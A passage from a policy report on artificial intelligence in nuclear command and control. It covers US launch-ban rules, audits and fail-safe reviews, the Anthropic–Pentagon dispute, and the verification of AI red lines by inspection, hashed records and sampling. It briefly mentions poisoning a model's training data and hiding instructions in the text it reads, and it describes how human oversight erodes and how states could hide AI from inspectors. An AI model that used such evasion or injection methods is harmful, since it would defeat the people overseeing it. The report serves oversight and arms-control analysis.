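Besides a launch ban, the Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 included wider rules for military AI. Liang reports that systems would have to let operators intervene and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. In the final act, record-keeping clauses will matter as much as a launch ban, because without records an auditor can do little to check whether the ban is being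 followed.

A ban on spending, like the one in the 2023 launch bill, would be stronger than another policy statement because officials who spend money in defiance of Congress risk discipline or even prosecution.

### The executive rule that disappeared

From October 2024 the United States had a domestic rule close to a red line on warning and advice. The framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum on AI banned using AI to remove a human in the loop "for actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). Agencies could get yearly waivers from the safeguards for other high-impact uses, but not from this ban.

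The ban probably no longer applies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance under that memorandum, so Trump probably rescinded it too. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the classified annex it orders on sensitive matters may restore the ban.

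The administration's stated reasons for cancelling Biden's memorandum had nothing to do with nuclear launch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". A month earlier, the administration had told the NPT conference that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases". The United States still declares the policy abroad, but the public rule that required American agencies to follow it has apparently gone. The loss may well be a side effect of cancelling a whole package. A state can avoid this problem by putting its nuclear rule in a separate document that a new president would have to cancel deliberately.

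The new memorandum requires the Pentagon's updated directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of "individuals" through which people exercise authority. A machine isn't an individual, so a dead hand system that launched without an officer would arguably break the rule. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which describes a human on the loop. A program that rates an attack while an officer watches would meet that definition. The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can go to court over either definition.

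Trump's order required Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), to be rewritten within 90 days, by early September 2026, and reviewed every year after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. The directive covers weapons, so even a strict rewrite would probably leave out most warning and advice software.

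| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover launch? | Does it cover warning and advice? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | In force as a statement of policy | Yes, for carrying out the president's decision | No | None stated, but no penalty either |
| October 2024 framework | Apparently rescinded | Yes | Yes, for critical actions | None for the nuclear ban |
| Directive 3000.09 | Rewrite ordered in June 2026 | Only through general rules on weapons | Mostly not | Waivers, with notice to Congress |
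| June 2026 memorandum | In force | Arguably, through "chain of command" | Only general duties | The president can amend it |

### From purchase to audit

Nuclear weapons already have safety standards that work somewhat like a launch red line. The Pentagon requires positive measures to prevent anyone from launching a weapon without proper orders, and to prevent inadvertent launch in both normal and credible abnormal conditions. These standards apply whether the fault is in a relay or a neural network. But they cover the weapon and its launch equipment, so they don't apply to a program that summarises intelligence for the president.

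The rules for certifying NC3 equipment are secret, so it is hard to know how well they would handle a learned model. A useful certificate would name the exact version of the software, the job it may do, the data it may receive, the equipment it may connect to and the date the certificate expires. "Approved for missile warning" is too broad, because an officer could keep using the certificate after engineers add a function that recommends responses.

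Buyers are also under pressure to move quickly. Trump's memorandum gave agencies 120 days to update their procurement so that they could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. An agency could therefore receive a model before the method for testing it was ready. For nuclear uses, it is safest to agree on the test first, because a command that already relies on a tool will find it hard to give up.

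Testers should also be independent of the command that wants the tool. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The office would probably have to test fewer systems or spend less time on each.

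The 2023 directive sensibly requires testers to check that a weapon's critical safety features still work after any change to its software, a procedure called regression testing. This is fairly straightforward for software that follows fixed rules. It is harder for an LLM because retraining that improves its summaries of Russian troop movements could make it worse at reporting uncertainty, and testers wouldn't know which abilities to recheck. They would have to repeat the planted-error exercises with each new version and the officers who use it.

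The last step is for an auditor to check whether everyone else did their job. The fiscal 2026 act's provisions on the B-21 bomber offer a model. The Air Force has to report its progress to Congress against milestones set at six-month intervals, and the head of the GAO has to assess whether the report is good enough. Congress could require the same for AI in NC3, with a list of every tool, its version, its certificate and its last test. The House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 text includes a section on a report every four years about the nuclear forces and their command system. That report could carry a public summary, but four years is far too long between checks on software.

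### Fail-safe reviews and a risk framework

An audit checks whether people followed the rules, so it can miss dangers that the rules don't cover. A fail-safe review looks for those dangers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review provided for an independent American review of this kind, covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the missile-warning system. The government has published few details of the findings, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers examined machine learning. The review began before LLMs were in wide use.

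In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on every country with nuclear weapons to hold new reviews that take account of AI. It argues that AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. It also wants governments to find out where AI is in use, including in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting outside the command system.

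This is the right place to start, because reviewers can't judge a tool they don't know about. They could take the briefing given to the person playing the president in one exercise and trace every statement in it to its source. A review every five or ten years would soon be out of date, so a state could also require a short review whenever software takes over a task from a person, such as rating an attack or choosing which reports to pass on.

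Independent reviewers are hard to find because almost everyone with the necessary clearances has worked for the nuclear forces or their contractors. Outside AI specialists would need clearances before they could join a review team.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more routine process in its memo on a risk assessment framework. Five organisations would write it together: STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, its policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence and the agency that maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then carry it out. The assessors would measure three things:

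- How often a model invents facts, using data like the data it would handle in service.
- How operators behave with it, including whether they trust it too much.
- How it stands up to attack, for example when someone poisons its training data or hides instructions in the text it reads.

Scrutiny would be strictest where a failure could lead directly to escalation. A program that models how warheads age would get a lighter assessment than one that helps a president decide, though the Federation notes that the warhead program could still leak technical secrets if badly protected.

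The Federation also wants DARPA and the AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that approves requirements for nuclear weapons. No current member specifically represents AI expertise. Membership would let DARPA and the AI office raise problems before the Pentagon has spent billions on a design.

The proposal has two gaps. It sets no pass mark, so the command could install a tool even after assessors had documented a serious weakness. STRATCOM would also help write the test, run it and use the tool. Its operational knowledge would help the assessment, but its overlapping roles make it less likely to refuse a tool. The council could fix much of this by declining to approve any tool that had failed an assessment by an office outside STRATCOM.

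### Suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

The companies that build the most advanced models could in theory act as another check. Their public usage policies typically forbid help with making nuclear weapons, but they do little to limit how a state that already has those weapons uses AI in its command system. Those limits have to come from the company's contract with the government.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion. The ban on autonomous warfare would presumably rule out a dead hand, but it wouldn't obviously stop an officer from asking Claude to rank strike options, because a person would still give the order.

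In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term on 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a nuclear scenario had come up in the talks. A defence official told the paper that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called the account false and said it had agreed to let the military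 use Claude for missile defence.

The scenario concerns whether a supplier could withhold a tool when the military has less than half an hour to act. It doesn't test a red line on launch, because shooting down a missile isn't a nuclear launch. If the official's account were accurate, the Pentagon would have good reason to worry, since a phone call could use up much of the time available. Trump's June memorandum turned this concern into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on.

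Amodei argued that current models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, a judgement that a model's maker is well placed to make. A maker could act on it by refusing a sale or restricting a use in advance, without having a switch that turns the system off during an attack. A state could accept those advance limits and still forbid the switch.

The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives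 the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the secretary had skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought in November that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

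Whatever the court decides, "any lawful use" makes the law the main limit on what the Pentagon does with a model. With the 2024 framework apparently gone, no public federal rule clearly forbids an LLM that recommends nuclear options. Refusals by suppliers are a weak substitute for a statute, because a company that refuses to supply such a model can lose the contract to a rival that agrees to.

Companies can still help to enforce a red line. A contract could require the supplier to announce every change to a model, keep the approved version available and provide logs that the military can't edit. None of these terms would let a company interfere in an operation. The memorandum's ban on unapproved changes already supports the first requirement, because a government can't approve a change it hasn't been told about.

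### Crossing the line without deciding to

A series of reasonable decisions can together remove the human judgement a red line is supposed to protect. Officials are less likely to notice this than a proposal to let a machine launch missiles.

Intelligence summaries are the easiest route for AI output to reach a nuclear decision. Even the 2024 framework allowed intelligence reports based "solely" on AI output as long as the reader got a warning. Suppose an AI-written report describes unusual activity at a Russian missile base. An analyst quotes it in a weekly assessment without the warning, and a briefer repeats the assessment to the president during a crisis. Neither has done anything out of the ordinary. Intelligence agencies now have to keep documentation on the AI systems, but it wouldn't show where the quoted sentence came from. An auditor would need a source history for each statement,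 copied along with the text every time.

Shared networks also blur the line. General Cotton told a 2024 conference that AI tools could help fuse nuclear and conventional operations, and Trump's memorandum directs agencies to make AI technologies available for several missions where possible. A program approved for tracking trucks in a conventional war could then start sending data to a display that nuclear planners use, without anyone applying to put AI into NC3. A log of data connections would reveal this if it showed who opened each one, when, and what passed through it. Auditors should compare the log with the certificates to check that no tool certified only for conventional use is sending data to a nuclear planning cell.

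A gradual increase in missed errors across updates may be the hardest failure to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers miss 1 percent of a warning program's errors and each monthly update raises that rate by a twentieth. No practical exercise could detect a rise from 1 percent to 1.05 percent, so every update would pass a comparison with the version before it. After a year the rate would be 1.8 percent, and after two years 3.2 percent. Testers can detect the increase only if they keep the version that officials originally approved and compare each new version with it. Replacing a supplier could change the rate in one step, so a command that had to remove Claude within 180 days would need to test its replacement from the beginning.

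Officers may also come to rely more on the program over time. Those who spent five minutes checking each alert in the first year may spend 20 seconds in the third, and eventually nobody may remember how to assess an attack without it. The Senate's fiscal 2027 draft would have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. A warning centre can track these changes by recording how long officers take over each alert, how often they disagree with the program, and how they score in exercises with the program switched off.

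Waivers leave the clearest record because someone has to sign them. A command might get a one-year exception to use an untested model during a tense period, then renew it because the tension hasn't ended. After four renewals, the exception has become normal practice. Congress would learn of some of these exceptions, but it must be notified only of waivers of the autonomous weapons directive. Under Trump's memorandum, exceptions that let agencies keep working with a barred supplier go to two White House advisers instead. A state needs a single register of every exception that affects its nuclear forces, with the date of the first approval and the number of renewals. The register can be secret, as long as someone outside the command reads it and can refuse the next renewal.

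## What inspectors could and could not check

A rival state's inspectors would see far less than a government's own auditors, who can ask to examine its software and logs and speak to its officers. Suppose China and the United States both promised to keep AI out of the equipment that sends launch orders. An American inspector who found the right Chinese terminal and had a whole day to examine it might still be unable to tell whether China had kept its promise.

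The evidence of a breach depends on the red line:

- An uncrewed vehicle that carries nuclear weapons is a large object. It needs a factory, a base and test runs, and satellites can photograph some of these.
- AI in the launch path is a program on a particular machine, or a cable that lets a program reach that machine. An inspector would have to be in the room.
- AI advice may be one paragraph in a briefing. An officer could get it from a laptop and delete it a minute later.
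- AI in warning is a learned model running among the ordinary programs that process radar and satellite data. The radar station looks the same with or without it.

### Why software is harder to inspect than a missile

Su and colleagues point out that AI doesn't necessarily change a weapon's physical signature, so it is extremely difficult to tell whether a military has used it. It may be even harder to tell how much the AI influenced a decision and what the people involved did. They think getting the necessary access to nuclear systems is practically impossible, even between states that cooperate.

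In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin calls any limit on AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images could show a state building silos and submarines, but nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code running on it, and a determined cheat can disguise what the code is for. Even with the code, inspectors might not be able to tell what a learned model is doing.

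An inspection also covers only the day it happens. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that turning a remotely controlled weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a software switch. A state needs months to build a missile, but a technician could install a program an hour after the inspectors leave. Surprise visits would help a little, but even they usually give some warning, and deleting a program takes seconds. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but no state has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

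The United States and China might not agree on where inspectors should look. Su and colleagues report that in China, NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American term is much broader. The two sides would therefore draw up very different lists of the "NC3 facilities" that inspectors had a right to visit. Inspectors would also have to determine whether any AI they found was in a prohibited place. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, calls "no AI in NC3" a garbled version of a narrower recommendation about decisions to use the weapons, and argues that AI has to be throughout the American system. If he is right, finding a learned model in a command centre would not by itself be evidence of a violation.

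Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a general explanation of why some technologies are hard to limit through arms control. They sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. States rarely managed to limit widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

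Launch terminals are more promising by these measures because they have a single purpose and no civilian equivalent, but that doesn't make them safe to show to an enemy.

### Enough to catch a cheat, too much to be safe

A state could prove that it was keeping almost any promise by letting inspectors look everywhere, but states refuse because inspectors would learn other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough for the other side to detect cheating without giving it a serious military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

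Their model gives a condition for the first requirement. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state will keep its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret cheating succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

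As an invented example, suppose S is 10 and G is 30. A missile programme that costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in time requires a detection rate of about 38 percent. Installing software costs almost nothing, so with the same chance of success the required rate rises to 50 percent. Software is also faster, which may raise the chance of succeeding in time. At 30 percent, the required rate is 86 percent, and at 40 percent even certain detection isn't enough.

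But G may be small for some of the uses that worry people most. A secret LLM adviser or automatic launch system gives a state no obvious advantage over its rivals. If G were also 10, the state would comply without any monitoring. Lin's pessimism therefore seems most justified for AI that hunts submarines, where a state could gain a great deal by cheating, and less justified for tools that mainly endanger their owner.

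There are many historical examples of the second requirement. After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow the regime. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the inspectors for this reason, and that American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in stock.

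Inspecting a nuclear command system is especially risky because it can reveal how to disable or deceive the system. An inspector who traces how a launch order reaches the crews also learns which cables to cut, and one who learns how a warning program separates missiles from debris also learns how to disguise a missile. The inspected state would fear losing its ability to retaliate and might respond by giving local commanders more authority to launch, which would increase the danger that the red line was meant to reduce.

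Technical evidence rarely settles how much monitoring is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and they couldn't determine whether three inspections were enough. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests.

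### What worked for missiles and warheads

States have overcome the trade-off before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three families of agreements. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent for AI in nuclear command.

| Agreements | How states verify or verified them | Record | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | States declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and watch the sites | Early versions repeatedly missed secret facilities | A list of declared software, with the same risk of undeclared copies |
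| American and Soviet or Russian limits on missiles and warheads | Satellites at first, later also data exchanges and on-site inspections | No known major failure of the strongest versions | Uncrewed nuclear vehicles |
| Bans on nuclear tests | Sensors, including a network of 300 stations, detect waves and particles from explosions | No known major failure of the current network | None, because running a program doesn't shake the ground |

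The strongest system in each family, including the later version of nuclear non-proliferation inspections, has no known major failure. A perfectly hidden violation wouldn't appear in the record, but these systems did detect the few serious attempts at violation that Baker could find. They also took a lot of work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of the 1991 START treaty.

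Baker draws the fairly hopeful lesson that, with enough preparation, the difficulties with AI would be no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. Every strong system also grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

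This lesson applies to a different problem, though, because Baker studies rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips, which takes big buildings and a lot of electricity. The study doesn't suggest that inspectors could find a small program in a bunker. A cautious first step might still work in the same way. For example, the sides could jointly inspect one retired launch terminal to find out what each could learn from it.

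The inspectors who would take that step no longer have a treaty to work under, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing visits with "cooperative technical means". That could work for missiles, which a state can display to a satellite, but a satellite can't read a hard disk.

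### Vehicles and launch circuits

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify because most of them have no room for people. Inspectors could check a drone by looking for a cockpit. A ban on only nuclear-armed ones would be a little harder to verify, since inspectors would also have to establish what the vehicle carries, but instruments can detect radiation from warheads at close range.

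Some cases would remain doubtful. The B-21 bomber has a cockpit, but an inspection on the ground couldn't show whether it would carry a crew in a war. A torpedo like Poseidon is carried inside a submarine, and no navy will let a rival inspect its submarines at sea. Inspectors could count such torpedoes in port and at the factory, and satellites could watch for the special submarines that carry them.

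Launch circuits are the next most promising target, because inspectors can see whether they are physically separate from AI systems. At a launch centre, for example, inspectors could follow every cable that leaves the launch terminal, confirm that none goes to a computer that runs AI, and put numbered seals on the unused ports. On a later visit, a broken seal would show that someone had opened a port.

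This would be good evidence about one terminal, but it wouldn't cover an undeclared second terminal or a new cable spliced in behind the wall. No one can completely isolate the terminal either, because it has to receive orders. The inspectors would need to trace the path of those orders back to the people who enter the codes, and the host would probably stop them long before they got there.

A state could instead switch off its AI systems and run a launch exercise in front of the inspectors. The exercise would meet one of Lin's tests by showing that people can launch without the AI, but inspectors couldn't tell from it whether the AI is able to launch on its own.

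### Sealed records of who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann consider inspecting software "virtually impossible", so they proposed that inspectors instead check that a person had ordered each attack. Gubrud (2014) explains in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a state could prove that a person controlled a particular use of a weapon, even though it may be unable to prove that the weapon *cannot* act by itself.

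The proposal, which they wrote for conventional weapons, works like this:

1. The control console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. The console computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can work back from the hash to the record.
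3. A "glass box", a device whose design everyone can examine, stores the hash with the time of the command.
4. A second glass box on the weapon receives the same hash and notes when the weapon fires. The command has to come first.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes from time to time. The state keeps the records.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the state produces the record, and the inspectors check it against the hash they already hold.

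The hash is a cryptographic commitment. It prevents the state from changing its account later, without revealing that account at the time. A nuclear command could use the same method for launch exercises and for changes to its launch equipment. It would have to hash each part of a record separately, so that it could reveal the two code entries without revealing the message. It would also have to add a secret random number to short entries. Otherwise an opponent could hash "option 1", "option 2" and so on until one matched.

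The logs' biggest weakness for nuclear weapons is that they would be checked only after an attack. Gubrud and Altmann designed their system to settle disputes at that stage, and they say that matters of strategic concern may need stronger measures. After a nuclear exchange, there may be nobody left to open the records. Vaynman and Volpe see the same drawback in any approach that regulates what states do with AI instead of what they possess, since the other side can respond only after the damage is done. They think that risk may be tolerable for emerging technologies in general. It is plainly intolerable for a nuclear launch, so the logs could at best help confirm good practice in peacetime.

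A hash also proves only that nobody changed the record, not that the record was true. A state could film an officer pressing buttons that did nothing. An automatic launch system with no glass box would leave no hashes. Even a perfect record of two officers entering their codes wouldn't show whether an AI tool had persuaded the president to give the order.

A rival could also use the times stored with the hashes to learn how often a command trains and when it is unusually busy. Daley warns that AI makes this kind of leak worse because it can extract more from harmless-looking data, including data collected years earlier. The state then offers less data, which makes the other side less certain and more inclined to demand access.

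### Answering one question and no others

The most successful inspection tools revealed a single fact. The 1987 INF treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, which were arranged differently. Coe and Vaynman add that the United States devised a sensor that would identify a banned missile as it left a factory without revealing details of permitted ones. The United States had first asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.

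A neutron count means the same thing to a Russian and an American physicist. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement for AI, since researchers who study the inside of neural networks don't yet agree on what they find there.

Inspectors may be able to check whether the software on a state's launch terminals has changed since the state declared it. They could keep a hash of the declared version and compare it with a hash of the installed version on each visit, without seeing any code. This wouldn't show whether the declared version contained AI, and a computer that had been tampered with could report the right hash while running different software. To prevent that, both sides would need to trust the device that reads the computer's memory.

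Engineers could also build equipment that makes cheating easier to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Hickey's argument, based on the INF treaty, that permitted and restricted AI systems should be technically easy to tell apart. Following this principle, engineers could build launch terminals from simple parts with too little memory for a modern model. An inspector who found a powerful chip inside would then have clear evidence of a breach. This design would exclude an LLM but not a simple dead hand, because fixed-rule automation would still fit in the available memory.

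Daley would require any monitoring system to let the inspected state check what information inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. This condition is sensible, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether it can work against a determined state. Recent research has reduced information leaks in only six limited verification tasks.

### Spies and insiders

Intelligence agencies can spy without the other side's permission, so states don't have to bargain over access. Coe and Vaynman find that states made agreements without inspections when spying was good enough. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships because nobody could hide one under construction. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once states could count missile silos by satellite.

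Satellites would reveal very little about AI in nuclear command, so intelligence agencies would have to rely on purchases, intercepted messages and human sources. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing that a state couldn't easily conceal, and this probably applies to an uncrewed nuclear vehicle. But a state could test an early-warning model indoors with recorded data.

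The evidence may also be unusable. If an American agency learned from a Russian officer that a launch system no longer needed human approval, publishing the report could get the officer killed and deprive the agency of its source. The government might know about the breach but be unable to prove it. Hacking into the system to confirm the report would be more dangerous, because Russia might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

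Insiders can reveal practices that satellites can't see, such as officers approving every AI warning without reading it. Gubrud and Altmann propose that national laws should require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. But few people know how a nuclear command system works, and anyone who reported a breach to a foreign inspector would risk prison or worse. A lack of reports would therefore not prove that a country was complying.

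Whistleblowers would also reveal more about some states than others, because an American engineer can go to Congress or a newspaper and a North Korean engineer has no such outlet. Coe and Vaynman found the same imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage and pressed for inspections that the more closed Soviet Union resisted.

### Why counting chips would help very little

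Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large models. Chips are an appealing target because, like uranium, they are physical and a few suppliers produce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes gathering chips in declared buildings, where inspectors could count them and check what they were doing or confirm that they were switched off.

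A missile-warning classifier may need very little computing power. For instance, a model with 10 million adjustable numbers takes up about 40 megabytes, so it fits on an old phone and could run on an ordinary computer. Limits on large training runs would not cover a model this small.

Although LLMs are large, a military doesn't have to train its own to use one as an adviser. It can adapt a public model, as the Chinese military did with one of Meta's, and copying a finished model doesn't require a large data centre. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a trained model that anyone can copy.

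Chip monitoring could slow down a state that wanted to build the most capable models in secret. But it would not show inspectors where a model is used, and every red line in nuclear command depends on that.

### Checking 20 components out of 200

No host would let inspectors examine everything, so they would have to choose what to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections of data centres to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Inspections of a command system could be limited in the same way.

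Suppose a state declares 200 components, such as terminals, message processors and display computers. Five of them contain forbidden AI, and the inspectors pick 20 at random. The first of the five escapes if it is among the 180 that they don't pick. Given that, the second escapes with a chance of 179 in 199, and so on:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 = 0.59

The inspectors therefore have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one forbidden component if they recognise AI whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, each of the five forbidden components has about a 5 percent chance of being both sampled and recognised, and the chance of finding at least one falls to about 23 percent.

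| Components inspected | Chance of a find if inspectors always recognise AI | Chance if they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 23% |
| 50 | 77% | 49% |
| 100 | 97% | 76% |
| 200 | 100% | 97% |

To reach a 90 percent chance, the inspectors would need to examine 74 components in the first case and 148 in the second. Inspectors who had seen 148 of the 200 components in a nuclear command system would know how to attack it.

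Repeating a small inspection once a year for five years would raise the chance of finding the software from 23 to 72 percent, if the state left the software in place and each component gave the inspectors an independent chance of recognising it. But a state would probably disguise all five components in the same way. If the disguise has a 50 percent chance of working, and either fools the inspectors every time or never does, one visit has about a 21 percent chance of success, and no number of visits can raise the total above 50 percent.

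Inspectors could also accuse a state falsely. If they wrongly identified AI in 2 percent of clean components, a state that had kept its promise would face at least one false finding in 33 percent of inspections, while the cheating state in the example would face a true one in only 23 percent. A finding would therefore have to lead to a closer look rather than be treated as proof of a violation.

All of these figures also assume that the list of 200 components is complete. A state that moved its forbidden software to an unlisted component would face no risk of detection, which is how the early nuclear inspections failed.

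### The easiest lines to check

The table rates four red lines. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above. The last column covers the risk of nuclear use that a ban would remove if it were fully respected.

| Red line | What inspectors could examine | How checkable | Easiest way to cheat | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncrewed nuclear vehicles | Vehicles, bases, factories and radiation from warheads | Fairly high | Fly a bomber without its crew once a war starts | Small, because few such weapons exist |
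| No AI in the launch path | Declared terminals, cables, seals and records of exercises | Low to moderate | Use an undeclared terminal, or connect the AI after the visit | Moderate, because a failure would be catastrophic but few states seem to want such a system |
| No AI in warning | Declared warning computers, if a state ever allowed it | Very low | Hide a small model among ordinary programs | Possibly large, but the ban would also rule out tools that prevent false alarms |
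| No AI advice | Almost nothing, apart from briefings that the state chooses to show | Close to zero | Ask an LLM on another network | Probably large |

Inspectors are best at checking large objects that few states have built and worst at checking the computers and briefings that shape what a president believes in the first ten minutes. A drafter would want nearly the reverse, because a mistake in those computers and briefings is more likely to start a war. Even if inspectors had confirmed in September 1983 that the Soviet Union had no uncrewed nuclear vehicles and no automatic launch circuit, Petrov's screen would still have shown a false warning of five missiles.

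The ranking could also distort a negotiation. Governments often say they will sign only what they can verify, and a treaty written to that standard would cover drones and perhaps a few sealed launch terminals. It would leave warning and advice to voluntary disclosure and dialogue.

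## Building confidence without inspection and handling a suspected breach

Although a state can't easily prove to a rival that its launch terminals contain no AI, it can explain what its promises mean, warn the rival before doing something that might look alarming, and agree on whom to call when something goes wrong. These confidence-building measures aren't binding, but they could lower the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other, as Lonergan argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

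### Six measures and what each would reveal

A shared glossary is the least demanding measure. American and Chinese specialists have discussed AI and national security since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. As Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains, the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a single version, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), and "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terms.

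Listing each state's definition separately may be more useful than merging them, because compromise wording can hide a disagreement. If China and the United States had promised "no AI in NC3", separate definitions would have shown that they meant different equipment. But a glossary can only help a rival understand a promise, not check whether the state is keeping it.

States could also exchange doctrine, for example by explaining what their officers do when an AI tool reports missiles and the radar shows none. Each side would learn what behaviour to expect and could compare it with what it sees in the other's exercises.

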